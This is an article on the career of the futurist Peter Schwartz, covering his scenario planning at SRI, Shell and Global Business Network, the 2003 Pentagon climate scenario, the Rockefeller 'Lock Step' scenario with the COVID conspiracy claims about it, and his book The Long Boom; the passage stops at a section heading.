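# Peter Schwartz, futurist: a professional biography

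## How did Peter Schwartz become a scenario planner at SRI and Shell?

Peter Schwartz (born 1946) is an American futurist and business executive who helped popularise scenario planning in business and government. Scenario planners test decisions against several stories of the future. Schwartz worked from 1972 to the end of 1981 at the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organisation in California now called SRI International. From 1982 to 1986 he headed scenario planning for the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell in London. In 1988 he co-founded Global Business Network (GBN), a scenario consultancy in Berkeley, California, which he left in 2011 for the software company Salesforce. His book *The Art of the Long View* (1991) became a standard text on scenario planning.

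Schwartz was born in a displaced persons camp in Stuttgart, Germany, to Hungarian Jewish parents who had been in concentration camps. The family lived in Norway until he was five, then emigrated to the United States in 1951 and settled in New Jersey. He earned a degree in aeronautical engineering from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in 1968. Before joining SRI, he taught high school in Philadelphia and worked on student housing at the University of California, Davis.

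### Scenarios, forecasts and Pierre Wack

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is. A scenario is a reasoned story of one way the future could go, and planners write it alongside others that go differently. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005), two of whom worked for Shell, point out in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that a planner who works out a budget with oil at $20 a barrel and again at $40 has only made two forecasts. A scenario also needs the chain of events that would lead to the price, because the chain shows managers what to watch for and where a decision would matter.

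The argument against relying on forecasts is that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will be much like today. Their forecasts do well while that holds but fail when conditions change sharply, which is when a company has most to lose. A drawback of scenarios is that no single strategy does best in all of them, so managers still have to choose a rule, such as betting on the most likely scenario or keeping their options open.

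Scenario planning began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute in California, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Kahn spent time with film people, and one of them, Leo Rosten, suggested calling the stories "scenarios", according to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future*, a profile in strategy+business. Kahn went on to found the Hudson Institute, which applied the technique to business and public policy. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a history based on planners' papers at Oxford, dates Shell's first scenario exercise to 1967, when two of its staff, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in a Hudson study of the world to the year 2000. The study described two possible worlds, one with free trade and continued growth and the other with protectionism and state control.

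Wack, a Frenchman who had studied with the mystic Georges Gurdjieff, moved to Shell's London headquarters in 1971 and became the leading figure in its scenario work. He cultivated what he called "remarkable people", unconventional outsiders who could challenge a planner's assumptions, and Schwartz later adopted both the phrase and the practice. The two differed, however, in their approach to scenarios. After Wack died in 1997, *Netview*, the newsletter of Schwartz's firm Global Business Network, published a tribute by the consultant Hardin Tibbs. Tibbs explained that Wack had searched above all for "predetermined elements", future events that present ones have already made certain, such as a flood downstream after heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Most later practitioners began instead with what was uncertain. Tibbs quoted Schwartz as calling the attempt to see the actual future through scenarios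 "a formidable intellectual task", which suggests that he respected Wack's ambition but had some doubt about it.

Shell's planners became famous for work they did before Schwartz was involved. In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's management, including a possible Middle East oil crisis. In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an embargo, and crude oil rose from around $2.50 to $11 a barrel within weeks, as Shell (2013) recounts in an anniversary history. Schwartz was then in his second year at SRI.

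The success was also less exact than later accounts suggest. Kleiner writes that the planners warned of prices as high as $10. But the highest price in the January 1973 scenario booklet was $6.15, in the "Energy Crisis" scenario, according to Michael Jefferson's *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). Jefferson became Shell's chief economist in January 1974 and kept the booklets.

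### SRI, 1972 to 1981

At SRI, Schwartz became director of the Strategic Environment Center. Its staff studied the business environment, lifestyles and consumer values, and did scenario planning for corporate and government clients, according to *Peter Schwartz*, the Long Now Foundation's biography of its former board member. This work covered more than Shell's six scenarios of 1972, which dealt mainly with economic growth, oil supply and oil prices. SRI also treated people's values and how they wished to live as driving forces, the pressures that shape events.

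Schwartz's colleague Willis Harman led the SRI work that produced "voluntary simplicity", the idea that people in rich countries might choose to consume less. Harman's ideas reached Shell well before Schwartz did. Jefferson recalls that Wack took up voluntary simplicity enthusiastically in 1976, but that he himself thought it of little use for energy scenarios. Jefferson expected the "rebound effect", in which more efficient use of energy leads people to use more of it, to matter more. He also credits Harman with the optimistic "New Belle Epoque" scenario that Wack favoured in 1974, although Andersson finds a "Belle Epoque" already in Shell's version of the 1967 Hudson study. Either way, Wack was borrowing from SRI in the mid-1970s, which probably helps explain why Shell later went to SRI for his successor.

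Schwartz's early books came out of the same interest in values. With James Ogilvy, later a co-founder of GBN, he wrote *The Emergent Paradigm: Changing Patterns of Thought and Belief* (1979). It argued that scholars in many fields were giving up simple, mechanical pictures of the world for complex ones, in which causes run in both directions and the observer's viewpoint matters. *Seven Tomorrows: Toward a Voluntary History* (1982), written with Ogilvy and the writer Paul Hawken, presented seven scenarios to general readers. Shell still kept its scenario books inside the company, so *Seven Tomorrows* was an early sign that Schwartz would take the method to a wider audience.

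### What Schwartz contributed to *WarGames*

Schwartz contributed to the premise of *WarGames* (1983), the film in which a teenage hacker nearly sets off a nuclear war. Most biographies of him list the film without describing his contribution. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, started with a story called *The Genius*, about a dying scientist modelled on Stephen Hawking and a rebellious boy who was the only person to understand him. The story had no computers in it. Lasker recalled in Wired's *WarGames* (2008), an oral history of the film, that in 1979 the two writers did not even know that home computers could connect to other computers.

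Research that year took Parkes and Lasker to SRI and to Schwartz. He told them about a new subculture of extremely bright youngsters who would soon be known as hackers. Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames* also credits him with connecting the boy in their story to the clever children then playing computer games. The details rest on memories nearly thirty years old, but Parkes and Lasker credit Schwartz even though they had every reason to claim the idea for themselves. They also agree that the technology came into the story later.

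Wired describes Schwartz as a "creative consultant" on the film. His biography on the website Edge lists him as a script consultant on it and on *Sneakers*, *Deep Impact* and *Minority Report*. Lasker and Parkes also co-wrote *Sneakers*, so at least that job seems to have followed from the first.

### Shell, 1982 to 1986

Wack and Newland left Shell in 1982, according to both Jefferson and Kleiner, and Schwartz moved to London that year to lead the scenario team within Group Planning, the head-office planning department. The team's method was famous, but Wack had concluded that scenarios alone did too little to change what he called "the mental maps of managers". Kleiner notes in strategy+business that Shell had often seemed to ignore its planners' warnings.

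During the 1980s the planners expanded the scenarios beyond energy markets to include politics and economics, and took them to the business units in workshops. According to the Long Now Foundation biography, the closest of these accounts to an official one, Schwartz's team studied business and political conditions around the world and helped Shell's top managers form "successful strategies". How far those strategies can be called successful depends on two subjects, the Soviet Union and the price of oil.

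**The Soviet Union.** In 1982 Shell's planners wrote a separate scenario for the centrally planned economies, their first focused on a particular part of the world. The scenario, named "Devolution", described a gradual opening of Central and Eastern Europe because those countries needed foreign technology and consumer goods. Cornelius and colleagues count the Soviet collapse among the changes that Shell anticipated, and Shell makes a similar claim. But as Cornelius and colleagues summarise it, the scenario described only a gradual opening. That is close to what Mikhail Gorbachev's government attempted after 1985, but far from the break-up of the state in 1991.

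Schwartz goes further in *The Art of the Long View*, writing that the team presented a scenario called "The Greening of Russia" to Shell's managing directors in 1983 and named Gorbachev, then little known abroad, as a man whose rise to power would signal deep change. The scenario certainly existed, because Kleiner saw its name on a mural at Shell's 2002 celebration of thirty years of scenario planning. But the summary by Cornelius and colleagues doesn't mention Gorbachev, so the most striking part of the story depends on Schwartz's account. It is also hard to divide the credit for the 1982 work between Schwartz and the planners he joined, because the handover took place that year.

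Shell reports that it opened refineries in Eastern Europe and closed or sold some in Western Europe. It does not attribute any of these decisions to a particular scenario, and it acknowledges that all major decisions draw on many people and many kinds of advice.

The evidence on falling oil prices is better, and it begins before Schwartz took over. In November 1979, with prices soaring after the Iranian revolution, Jefferson's planning group at Shell's European office issued a scenario called "Hard Times", in which the oil price rose sharply, eventually fell and then recovered modestly. Group Planning in London produced its own "Hard Times" in March 1981, and Jefferson used the European one that year to persuade Shell's refining planners not to expand. In 1982 Newland recited "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors to describe what was about to happen to OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting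 countries. By the time Schwartz took over, the idea of a price collapse was already familiar inside Shell, if not widely accepted.

Schwartz's team included a sharp drop in the oil price in its scenarios of both 1982 and 1984. The fullest version was "Next Wave", which Group Planning presented in October 1984 alongside a contrasting scenario, "Divided World". In "Next Wave", oil, then about $28 a barrel, could fall to $18 by 1986 or 1987. Cornelius and colleagues name tighter credit and the growing burden of the US budget deficit as a key driver.

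The scenario covered much more than oil. According to Andersson, it described a world economy entering a new phase, driven by innovation, an achievement-minded younger generation and more creative management, in which physical limits on resources would not hold back growth. She attributes part of this to GBN in 1985, but GBN did not yet exist, and the papers she cites are Shell's own from 1984. Some of the optimism of Schwartz's later books was therefore already present in his work for Shell.

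The planners then had to get managers to take cheap oil seriously, and their first attempt failed. Senior managers wanted a forecast, and said they would think about such a world once somebody told them when the price would fall, how far, and for how long. Arie de Geus, one of Shell's senior planners, recalled in The Systems Thinker's *Scenario-Based Planning* that Group Planning then turned the scenario into an exercise. It told the top managers to suppose that it was April 1986 and that oil had dropped to $16 from $30 at the end of 1985. They were not to argue about whether this would happen, only to work out how their governments would react and what competitors and Shell would do.

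After these discussions, by de Geus's account, Shell set 150 engineers to work on a cheaper oil platform that would still be profitable if prices dropped. In April 1986, oil was $10 a barrel. While other companies announced large layoffs, Shell had at least begun to prepare for low prices.

This is the best case for the scenario work of Schwartz's years, because it links a scenario to a decision and the decision to an event. But the story comes from an insider, who credits Group Planning as a whole, and the engineers were a small part of a very large company. De Geus said in a lecture that up to 70% of Shell's available capital had gone into exploration and production since the early 1970s. By his account, that side of the business had grown from some 30% of the group's portfolio to about half by the time the price fell, so even after the exercise Shell was heavily invested in the business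 that cheap oil hurt most.

"Next Wave" was right about the direction and timing of the fall in oil prices but too cautious about its depth. Cornelius and colleagues say that accuracy matters less in scenario planning than identifying the driving forces and explaining how they work. "Next Wave" does worse by that standard, because prices fell sharply after Saudi Arabia raised its output in late 1985, which has more to do with Newland's picture of OPEC losing its unity than with American credit and deficits.

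People who have studied Shell's planning disagree about how valuable it was. Jefferson values the scenarios highly and used them in several jobs, but he faults the central planners for not focusing soon enough on the price collapse and recovery of the mid-1980s. "Hard Times" was his own work, so he has an interest in the matter, but the dates support his criticism because that scenario came five years before "Next Wave". Andersson makes a more basic objection, that Shell used scenarios mainly to imagine and promote a future in which multinational oil companies kept their place. She describes Schwartz as Wack's disciple, who continued the "mythologization" of the method. Her article deals mainly with the years up to 1976, and she does not test the 1986 story, so her criticism applies more to how Schwartz later presented Shell's record than to what his team did there.

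Schwartz left Shell in 1986, the year the oil price collapsed. Joop de Vries, who had worked with Wack, took over the scenario team, and Schwartz moved to Berkeley the following year.

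## What did Schwartz build at Global Business Network and the Long Now Foundation?

In Berkeley, Schwartz set out to develop scenarios for many companies, as Shell's planners had done for Shell. His four partners were Stewart Brand, Jay Ogilvy, Napier Collyns and Lawrence Wilkinson. Collyns had worked with Wack on Shell's 1972 scenarios. Ogilvy, already Schwartz's co-author, had directed research for SRI's Values and Lifestyles Program, which studied consumers through their values. Wilkinson was a financier and media producer in the San Francisco Bay Area.

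Brand had the widest circle of acquaintances. In 1968 he had founded the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and books for people setting up communes, and in the mid-1980s he co-founded the WELL, an early online discussion system. He then organised private conferences for Shell, Volvo and AT&T, according to his Mythic Journeys biography. Samantha Culp, in Whole Earth Redux's *Access to Cool*, traces the conferences to a request from Arie de Geus at Shell and says Schwartz helped organise them. GBN's own history, quoted in SourceWatch's *Global Business Network*, also credits de Geus, fellow Shell planner Kees van der Heijden and former Volvo executive Bo Ekman with helping to create the firm. The founders therefore had corporate contacts and a kind of event they could sell before they opened for business.

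Sources disagree about when GBN was founded. Culp writes that the partners established it in 1987, at a meeting around Schwartz's dining table, and Trackii's *Jay Ogilvy* also gives 1987. The Long Now Foundation and Mythic Journeys give 1988. Most likely the partners agreed to start the firm in 1987 and began trading the next year. This fits Culp's account of the trips that Brand and Schwartz ran before GBN existed, which were called "Learning Conferences" until GBN renamed them "Learning Journeys". A trip to Costa Rica in June 1988 still had the old name.

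### What the members paid for

GBN sold annual memberships. By Culp's account, the basic fee was $25,000 at first. In 1998 The Economist reported that GBN had nearly 100 clients, including IBM, AT&T, the government of Singapore and the National Education Association, an American teachers' union. It said each paid $35,000 a year, which comes to almost $3.5 million. The Irish Times' *What is GBN?* calls the firm a "$4.5-million agency" without explaining the figure, but if it means yearly income, memberships made up most of it.

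For this money, a company could send its staff to "WorldView" meetings with GBN's outside experts. It also received reports, a monthly selection of books chosen by Brand, and access to a private GBN discussion on the WELL. Some of the material had little obvious connection with business. The issue of *Netview* that GBN sent to members in 1998 with the tributes to Wack also included Sherry Turkle on how people behave online; the biologist Lynn Margulis and her co-author Dorion Sagan on what was wrong with universities; and a founder of the cypherpunks, a group of cryptography activists, on protecting one's identity online. The Learning Journeys took executives rafting in New Mexico and walking through the Costa Rican jungle.

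GBN charged extra for scenario projects for a single client. During the 1990s it examined military threats over the next thirty years for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, including the possibility of decades of peace. It worked on the future of telecommunications for AT&T and on the future of women for the vice chairman of L'Oréal. For Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, it considered what might follow from the Los Angeles riots and a collapse of the state's economy.

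Culp describes one GBN research project in detail. Brand had proposed that by the mid-1990s more than half the world's people would be under twenty, and that global media would give them a common culture. In 1989 GBN gave the writer Will Baker a $5,500 travel budget to test this idea of a "global teenager". Baker and a 17-year-old photographer visited twelve countries in six weeks, handing out a questionnaire and asking teenagers to rank picture cards for things like family, water, television and voting.

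Most put family first and education second, much as their parents might have. Baker found no common character among them, only a shared taste for American goods that many could not afford. He published the results in *Whole Earth Review*, the catalogue's successor, along with his doubts about the method and about working for firms he called "pilotfish for multinationals". GBN kept the raw material for its clients. The whole travel budget was less than a quarter of one company's yearly fee, and six weeks was far too short for the question. Still, Baker reported that the idea he had gone to test was mostly wrong.

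De Geus could name a decision that came out of Shell's exercise on cheap oil, but the accounts of GBN list clients and subjects without tracing any client's decision to a GBN scenario. One reason may be that consultants keep their clients' business private. Another is that a membership mainly offered exposure to new ideas, and the effect of that exposure is rarely visible in any one decision.

Shell's reputation helped sell the service. The Irish Times said that Shell had been the only company in the world to predict the 1973 oil crisis, and presented Schwartz and Collyns as veterans of the group that made the prediction. The claim overstated the accuracy of Wack's scenarios, and Schwartz had not yet joined Shell in 1973.

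### The network and its critics

GBN called its outside experts "remarkable people", a term taken from Wack. By the time of the Irish Times article there were more than 100 of them, including the musicians Brian Eno and Laurie Anderson and the novelists William Gibson and Bruce Sterling. SourceWatch's list for 2010 also includes several people from Schwartz's earlier career, among them Lasker and Parkes, who wrote *WarGames*, and Ted Newland of Shell. Art Kleiner, whose profile of Wack is one of the main accounts of Shell's planning, is on the list too. Some of the history of scenario planning therefore comes from people connected to Schwartz's firm, though that does not necessarily make Kleiner's account wrong.

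The actor Peter Coyote, an old friend of Brand's and a veteran of San Francisco's 1960s counterculture, accepted an invitation to join the network but later withdrew, giving up a yearly fee of $2,500. Citing John Markoff's biography of Brand, Culp reports that Coyote felt GBN was using him as "window dressing" to sell expensive ideas to companies. Of the network's 90 members in 1994, only 15 were women and three were not white, according to figures Culp takes from the historian Fred Turner. This was a weakness in the method as well as a matter of fairness, because planners consult outsiders to catch what colleagues from similar backgrounds tend to miss.

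Turner gives the most influential interpretation of GBN in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). He describes the firm as one of Brand's "network forums", places where people from separate worlds met, worked together and developed a shared language. The *Whole Earth Catalog* had done this for commune dwellers and engineers, and GBN did it for executives, scientists, artists and former hippies, who then took the language back to their own work.

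Turner argues that business could easily accept the ideals of the part of the counterculture that Brand served, which had turned away from politics early on and put its hopes in technology and changes in consciousness. He therefore sees less of a sellout here than other writers, who say that business absorbed the ideals of the 1960s. At GBN, executives gained some of the counterculture's glamour, and its veterans gained money and a hearing in large companies. Turner adds that Brand and his colleagues made their names as journalists by reporting on communities they had built themselves. Kevin Kelly, for example, was both a member of GBN's network and executive editor of Wired, which presented GBN's members as part of a new elite.

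In her 2007 review "How the Internet Got Its Groove", in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Marjory Blumenthal objected that Turner makes Brand too central to the history of the internet and the "new economy". GBN's origins partly support this criticism. Brand supplied many of the people and much of the style, but the scenario method and many of the corporate connections came from Shell and SRI, through Schwartz, Collyns and Ogilvy. Turner's account explains GBN's appeal better than it explains what the firm did for its clients.

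GBN's close work with companies exposed its advisers to charges of conflict of interest. In August 2007 National Public Radio reported that many environmentalists were reconsidering nuclear power, but named only one, Brand. According to PR Watch's *NPR Urged to Follow the Money on Nuclear Issues*, the media watchdog Fairness and Accuracy in Reporting complained that NPR had not mentioned Brand's financial ties to the industry through GBN. More than a dozen of the 192 clients listed on GBN's website produced or promoted nuclear energy, including General Electric, Bechtel and Électricité de France.

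SourceWatch quotes the complaint but no reply from Brand or GBN. The complaint was about disclosure, and it was fair, because listeners judging an environmentalist's change of mind would have wanted to know about the clients. The figures don't show that anyone paid Brand for an opinion, however, and some of the ties may have been old, since GBN seems to have built up its client list over many years.

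### The 2003 climate study

GBN's best-known government work was for Andrew Marshall, who ran the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank. In 2003 Marshall asked Schwartz and his colleague Doug Randall what a sudden change in the climate would mean for American security. The Associated Press reported that the Pentagon paid about $100,000 for the work.

*An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications* (Schwartz and Randall, 2003) starts from the possibility that gradual warming could cause sudden cooling. An ocean current carries warm water north through the Atlantic and keeps Europe mild. It depends on salty, dense water sinking in the far north. Melting ice and heavier rain make that water fresher and lighter, so less of it sinks and the current slows or stops.

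They modelled the scenario on an event 8,200 years ago, when temperatures in Greenland fell by about 5 degrees Fahrenheit and the cold lasted roughly a century. That event was less severe than the Younger Dryas, which began about 12,700 years ago, cooled Greenland by at least 27 degrees and lasted 1,300 years, but more severe than the Little Ice Age, which lasted from about 1300 to 1850.

In the scenario, the world warms faster until 2010. In 2007 a storm breaks the Dutch sea defences and makes The Hague unlivable. The current collapses in 2010, and by 2020 northern Europe is up to 6 degrees colder, with nearly 30% less rain. Droughts last the whole decade in southern China and northern Europe, and crop yields fall by 10 to 25%.

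The study then links weather to war through "carrying capacity", the number of people the Earth can support. Schwartz and Randall drew on the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc, who argues that people who must choose between starving and raiding will raid. In the scenario, countries with reserves, such as the United States and Australia, close their borders, while others fight over what remains. French and German forces skirmish over the Rhine in 2022, American and Chinese navies confront each other in the Persian Gulf in 2025, and nuclear weapons spread to Japan, Germany and Egypt, among others.

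The link between shortages and war is the weaker half of the argument. Schwartz and Randall acknowledged that scholars disagree about whether shortages cause wars or only set off conflicts that already have other causes, and they called the security implications "only hypothetical". Their recommendations were more modest than their scenario. They wanted better climate models, measures of each country's vulnerability, and steps such as improved water management that would be worth taking whatever happened. Their boldest recommendation was to study whether adding gases such as hydrofluorocarbons to the atmosphere could offset the cooling.

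Schwartz and Randall cautioned at the start of the study that the scenario was plausible but "not the most likely". They added that the scientists they interviewed thought it extreme, because the changes would probably affect only a few regions and might be much smaller.

Fortune correctly reported in January 2004 that the study did not pretend to be a forecast. A month later The Observer, a British newspaper, presented the same unclassified document as a secret report that American defence chiefs had suppressed. In the version that South Africa's Mail & Guardian reprinted as *Disaster looms*, major European cities "will be sunk beneath rising seas" and nuclear conflict "will erupt". Democracy Now!'s *Now The Pentagon Tells Bush* (2004) repeated this as the Pentagon's prediction. One reader of Boing Boing (2004) noticed that a future its inventors called plausible but not the most likely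 was being presented as a near certainty.

The press caused only part of the confusion. Schwartz and Randall offered their scenario as an alternative to the usual picture of gradual warming, but they developed no others, and they wrote the study's scenario in the present tense with a date for each disaster. In one caption they described early evidence that the collapse of the current "may be imminent", and they told readers in another passage to prepare for the "inevitable effects" of abrupt climate change. Even Marshall used the language of forecasting when he told reporters that much of what the study "predicts is still speculation", according to AFP's *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned* (2004). His spokesman added that the study had not fully met Marshall's needs and would not go to Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary.

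The two consultants defended the scenario differently. Randall told the reporter Seth Borenstein, in *Climate change could cause global woe* (2004), that it was unlikely and that the Pentagon often thinks about the unthinkable. Schwartz insisted that it was not impossible and could happen within five to fifteen years. He compared it with earlier scenarios that had come true, such as planning in 1983 for the end of the Soviet Union. Other accounts of Shell's work claim less about the Soviet Union. By citing scenarios that had come true, Schwartz also invited people to judge the new one by whether it came true.

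The scenario failed that test, because the current did not collapse in 2010 and Europe did not turn cold. Ten years after the study, Rowan Scarborough emphasized this failure in The Washington Times, in *Pentagon wrestles with bogus climate warnings as funds shifted to green agenda*, again treating the scenario as a prediction. Yet Scarborough, a hostile writer with no reason to exaggerate the study's influence, also noted that it was credited with starting the movement to link climate change with national security. Schwartz and Randall had sought this result, asking the government to treat abrupt climate change as a security concern even though the risk was "quite possibly small".

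### The sale to Monitor and the end of GBN

By the time of the Pentagon study, GBN belonged to Monitor Group, a management consultancy. It joined Monitor in December 2000, according to its own history, though some accounts give 2001, perhaps because it joined at the very end of the year. Eamonn Kelly, formerly head of strategy at Scotland's economic development agency, had been GBN's chief executive since 1999. Schwartz remained chairman and became a partner in Monitor.

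The new owner soon ended the membership service, which had been the most unusual part of GBN's business. Companies had paid up to $40,000 a year to belong, according to LittleSis' *Global Business Network*. GBN concentrated instead on scenario consulting and training. The network of experts survived. Kaiser Kuo, a technology journalist in Beijing, joined it in the mid-2000s. He recalls in Sinica's *The Art of the Plausible* that GBN kept its "funky, book-stuffed" office in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, and brought network members together for one or two days at a time to work on clients' scenarios.

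Ogilvy left in 2009 to become dean of a business school. GBN was still producing well-known work, such as its 2010 scenarios for the Rockefeller Foundation, when Schwartz moved to Salesforce in 2011. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, completed its purchase of Monitor in January 2013 (Consulting Magazine, *Deloitte Completes Acquisition of Monitor*, 2013), and GBN then stopped operating as a separate business. Its former staff took the method elsewhere. Kelly became Deloitte's chief futurist, Randall led a consultancy called Monitor 360, and others set up their own scenario practices.

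### The Long Now Foundation

Schwartz and Brand also worked together on the Long Now Foundation, which Brand, the computer designer Danny Hillis and others founded in San Francisco in 1996 to encourage people to think in terms of thousands of years. Its best-known project is Hillis's design for a mechanical clock that would run for 10,000 years inside a mountain in Texas. The foundation writes years with five digits, so its biographies of Schwartz give GBN's founding year as "01988".

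The foundation drew on the same circle as GBN. Hillis and Eno, who gave it its name, both belonged to GBN's network, and Gresham College's *Stewart Brand* lists Brand as the foundation's president and a managing director of GBN at the same time. GBN's scenarios were meant to help clients make decisions, usually about the next few years or decades, while the foundation's 10,000-year clock is meant to change how people think about time in general.

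Schwartz had a smaller part in the Long Now Foundation than Brand did. The foundation described him as a board member in an early biography and describes him as an emeritus member in its current one. Both list him as a co-founder of GBN, but neither lists him as a co-founder of the foundation or mentions a project he led there.

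## What do Schwartz's main books argue, and how well have they held up?

*The Art of the Long View* (1991) gave non-members of GBN much of the firm's method for the price of a book, and its appendix set out the method in eight steps. Schwartz's later books were less about method and more about the future.

### The method of *The Art of the Long View*

The management-training website Mind Tools summarises the eight steps roughly as follows.

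1. Planners start with a decision that managers have to make, and with the assumptions those managers already hold.
2. They list the key factors that would make the decision succeed or fail, such as customers, suppliers and competitors.
3. They look for the driving forces behind those factors, which may be social, economic, political, environmental or technological. Some are predetermined, while others could go either way.
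4. They rank the factors and forces by importance to the decision, and again by uncertainty. The two or three that come high on both lists are the critical uncertainties. Predetermined forces can't separate one scenario from another, because they turn out the same in all of them.
5. They choose the "scenario logics", the basic differences between the scenarios. Planners usually treat each critical uncertainty as a line between two extremes. Crossing two lines gives four combinations, and each is the starting point for a different story.
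6. They write the stories, giving every important factor a place in each.
7. They return to the decision and ask how it would turn out in each scenario. If it looks good in only one, it is a gamble, and they look for ways to change it.
8. They pick signposts, early signs that events are moving towards one scenario and away from the others.

SRI's older technique, which Schwartz and his co-authors used in *Seven Tomorrows*, began with ready-made headings such as "best case" and "worst case". In the newer method, planners have to work out what they don't know before they choose the scenarios. It spread so widely that, according to *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007), most practitioners did not know it was only one of more than two dozen techniques.

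They also point out its main weakness, which is that two uncertainties are rarely enough. Five uncertainties with three possible outcomes each would give 243 combinations, more stories than anyone can write or remember. The four-box matrix makes the problem manageable by leaving out most of the uncertainty. The arts and research group FoAM, which uses the method in workshops as short as half a day, warns in *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach* that the results are "not too surprising" and tend to be caricatures of the present.

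Much therefore depends on who does the ranking. In a talk published as *Scenario Planning for the Long-term*, Schwartz described nine men at IBM who forecast in 1980 that the company would sell 241,683 personal computers in five years. He put the correct figure at 25 million. GBN also failed with Mexico. Two weeks before the peso collapsed in December 1994, it offered three scenarios for the country, which Schwartz summed up as good, better and best.

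Schwartz blamed a lack of diversity in the room for this and for every other time he had been wrong. He may be right, but the group should have caught the mistake at step 5, whoever was in it, because three pleasant scenarios do not cover the range of what could happen.

Choosing driving forces is no easier. *The Art of the Long View* has a chapter on the "global teenager" as a new driving force, although Will Baker had found little to support the idea during his trip for GBN.

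### Four scenarios from two uncertainties

GBN used the method in its work for the Rockefeller Foundation's *Scenarios for the Future of Technology and International Development* (2010). The year-long project was about how technology might affect the obstacles to resilience and fair growth in poor countries over the next 15 to 20 years. That is a much less specific starting point than the decision Schwartz recommends in step 1.

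The project team collected driving forces from research and from interviews with the foundation's staff and grantees and with outside experts. They treated population growth and the rise of China and India as predetermined. At a workshop, participants chose two critical uncertainties from a longer list that included conflict, natural disasters and where new technology would come from.

The first, "political and economic alignment", meant how freely goods, money, people and ideas cross borders and how well governments cooperate. The second, "adaptive capacity", meant how well a society copes with change, which depends partly on education, trust and the free exchange of ideas. Combining the two produced four scenarios.

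| | High adaptive capacity | Low adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong alignment** | *Clever Together*: countries work together on climate change, disease and poverty | *Lock Step*: governments tighten their control, innovation slows and citizens eventually resist |
| **Weak alignment** | *Smart Scramble*: the recession drags on, and communities devise makeshift local solutions | *Hack Attack*: repeated disasters weaken governments, and criminals thrive |

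Each scenario would suit a different kind of foundation. In Lock Step, many governments turn away charities that promote universal rights, so a foundation needs diplomats. In Hack Attack, a foundation has to protect itself against fraud and may retreat to a few countries it knows well. In Smart Scramble, good inventions stay where they began, so a foundation is most useful when it helps them spread.

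Lock Step also fits the matrix imperfectly. It belongs in a corner with strong alignment, yet its story includes virulent nationalism, regional computer networks and a fight over technical standards in which America and Europe retaliate against Russia and India. The matrix's two axes created four corners, and each needed a story, whether or not a convincing one existed.

### Why readers took Lock Step for a plan

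Lock Step opens with a pandemic in 2012, when a new influenza from wild geese infects nearly 20% of the world's people and kills 8 million in seven months. Governments impose quarantines, compulsory masks and temperature checks, and keep much of their new power after the disease fades. The writers used the pandemic to explain how the world might come to accept tighter control, but it was not one of the two critical uncertainties.

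In July 2020, social media users shared a supposed page from a Rockefeller manual called "Operation Lockstep". It described exaggerating case numbers and using lockdowns to prepare people for harsh laws. Snopes' *Was the COVID-19 Pandemic Planned in Rockefeller's 'Operation Lockstep'?* (2020) explained that no such manual existed and that the text was not in the real report. A popular quotation about creating a "prison state" was not in the report either, and seems to have come from a blogger's interpretation.

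The genuine text also misled people. In June 2021 Thierry Baudet, a far-right member of the Dutch parliament, read passages from Lock Step in a video and linked them to COVID-19. A Facebook user then shared the video as proof that the pandemic had been planned at least ten years earlier. The fact-checker Tom Kertscher rated the claim false in *2010 Rockefeller Foundation report does not show that the COVID-19 was planned* (2021).

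The way GBN wrote scenarios made this mistake easier. Lock Step is written in the past tense, with dates, like a history. The writers warned that the scenarios were "stories, not forecasts" and that names and dates only stood for types of events, but the warning came before the stories, so someone reading an excerpt would not see it.

An excerpt of Lock Step also leaves out the other three scenarios, which show that nobody was following a single plan. Even before COVID-19, readers paid the most attention to Lock Step. In a 2012 mailing-list post titled after the report, *Scenarios for the Future of Technology and International Development*, a reader recalled that online critics in 2010 had mainly attacked the "Big Brother" scenario. GBN had run into much the same trouble with its 2003 climate study, and presenting Lock Step with three alternatives did not prevent it from happening again.

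The details of Lock Step also fit poorly with the idea that it was a plan for COVID-19. COVID-19 began seven years later than the pandemic in the scenario. Lock Step put a disproportionate share of the deaths in Africa, Southeast Asia and Central America, but by July 2020 the United States had the most deaths of any country.

### *The Long Boom*

*The Art of the Long View* included three scenarios for the world in 2005, while *The Long Boom* offered one main scenario, which was optimistic. Schwartz and Peter Leyden, an editor at Wired, published it as the magazine's cover story in July 1997. They turned it into a book in 1999 with Joel Hyatt, the founder of Hyatt Legal Services, who was then teaching entrepreneurship at Stanford.

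The book described an economic boom from 1980 to 2020. Information technology would drive the first half and biotechnology the second, while open markets spread the gains and hydrogen fuel cells helped limit the environmental damage. The argument was partly moral. Fewer than a quarter of the world's 6 billion people lived middle-class lives, and the authors thought it indefensible to tell the poorest 2 billion that growth had to stop.

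The reviewer for Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, found this vision "compelling and achievable". He or she also wrote that the authors "predict" twenty more years of growth and, a few paragraphs later, that their book was not a book of predictions.

*The Long Boom* based its vision on sustainable growth of 4% to 6% a year, which would double output in about 18 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. From 2000 to 2019 the world economy grew by about 3% a year at market exchange rates, which doubles output in about 23 years. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, which gives more weight to China and India, growth was nearly 4%.

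On that second measure, world growth was well within the range for several years before the 2008 financial crisis, and close to the bottom of it over the whole period. US growth, at about 2% a year, was far below the range.

The predictions about technology were fairly accurate. In *The end of the Long Boom*, a hostile New Statesman article, Will Dunn (2022) accepts that the 1997 essay was roughly right about video calls and too cautious about computer chips. The essay predicted that Intel would make a billion-transistor chip around 2010, and Intel made one in 2005.

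The political predictions did much worse. Schwartz and Leyden expected Britain to adopt the euro, growth to make China more democratic, and Russia to have the basis of a solid economy by about 2005, with little reason to fear backsliding. They also expected Americans to become more generous to the poor and more welcoming to immigrants.

### The ten things that could end the boom

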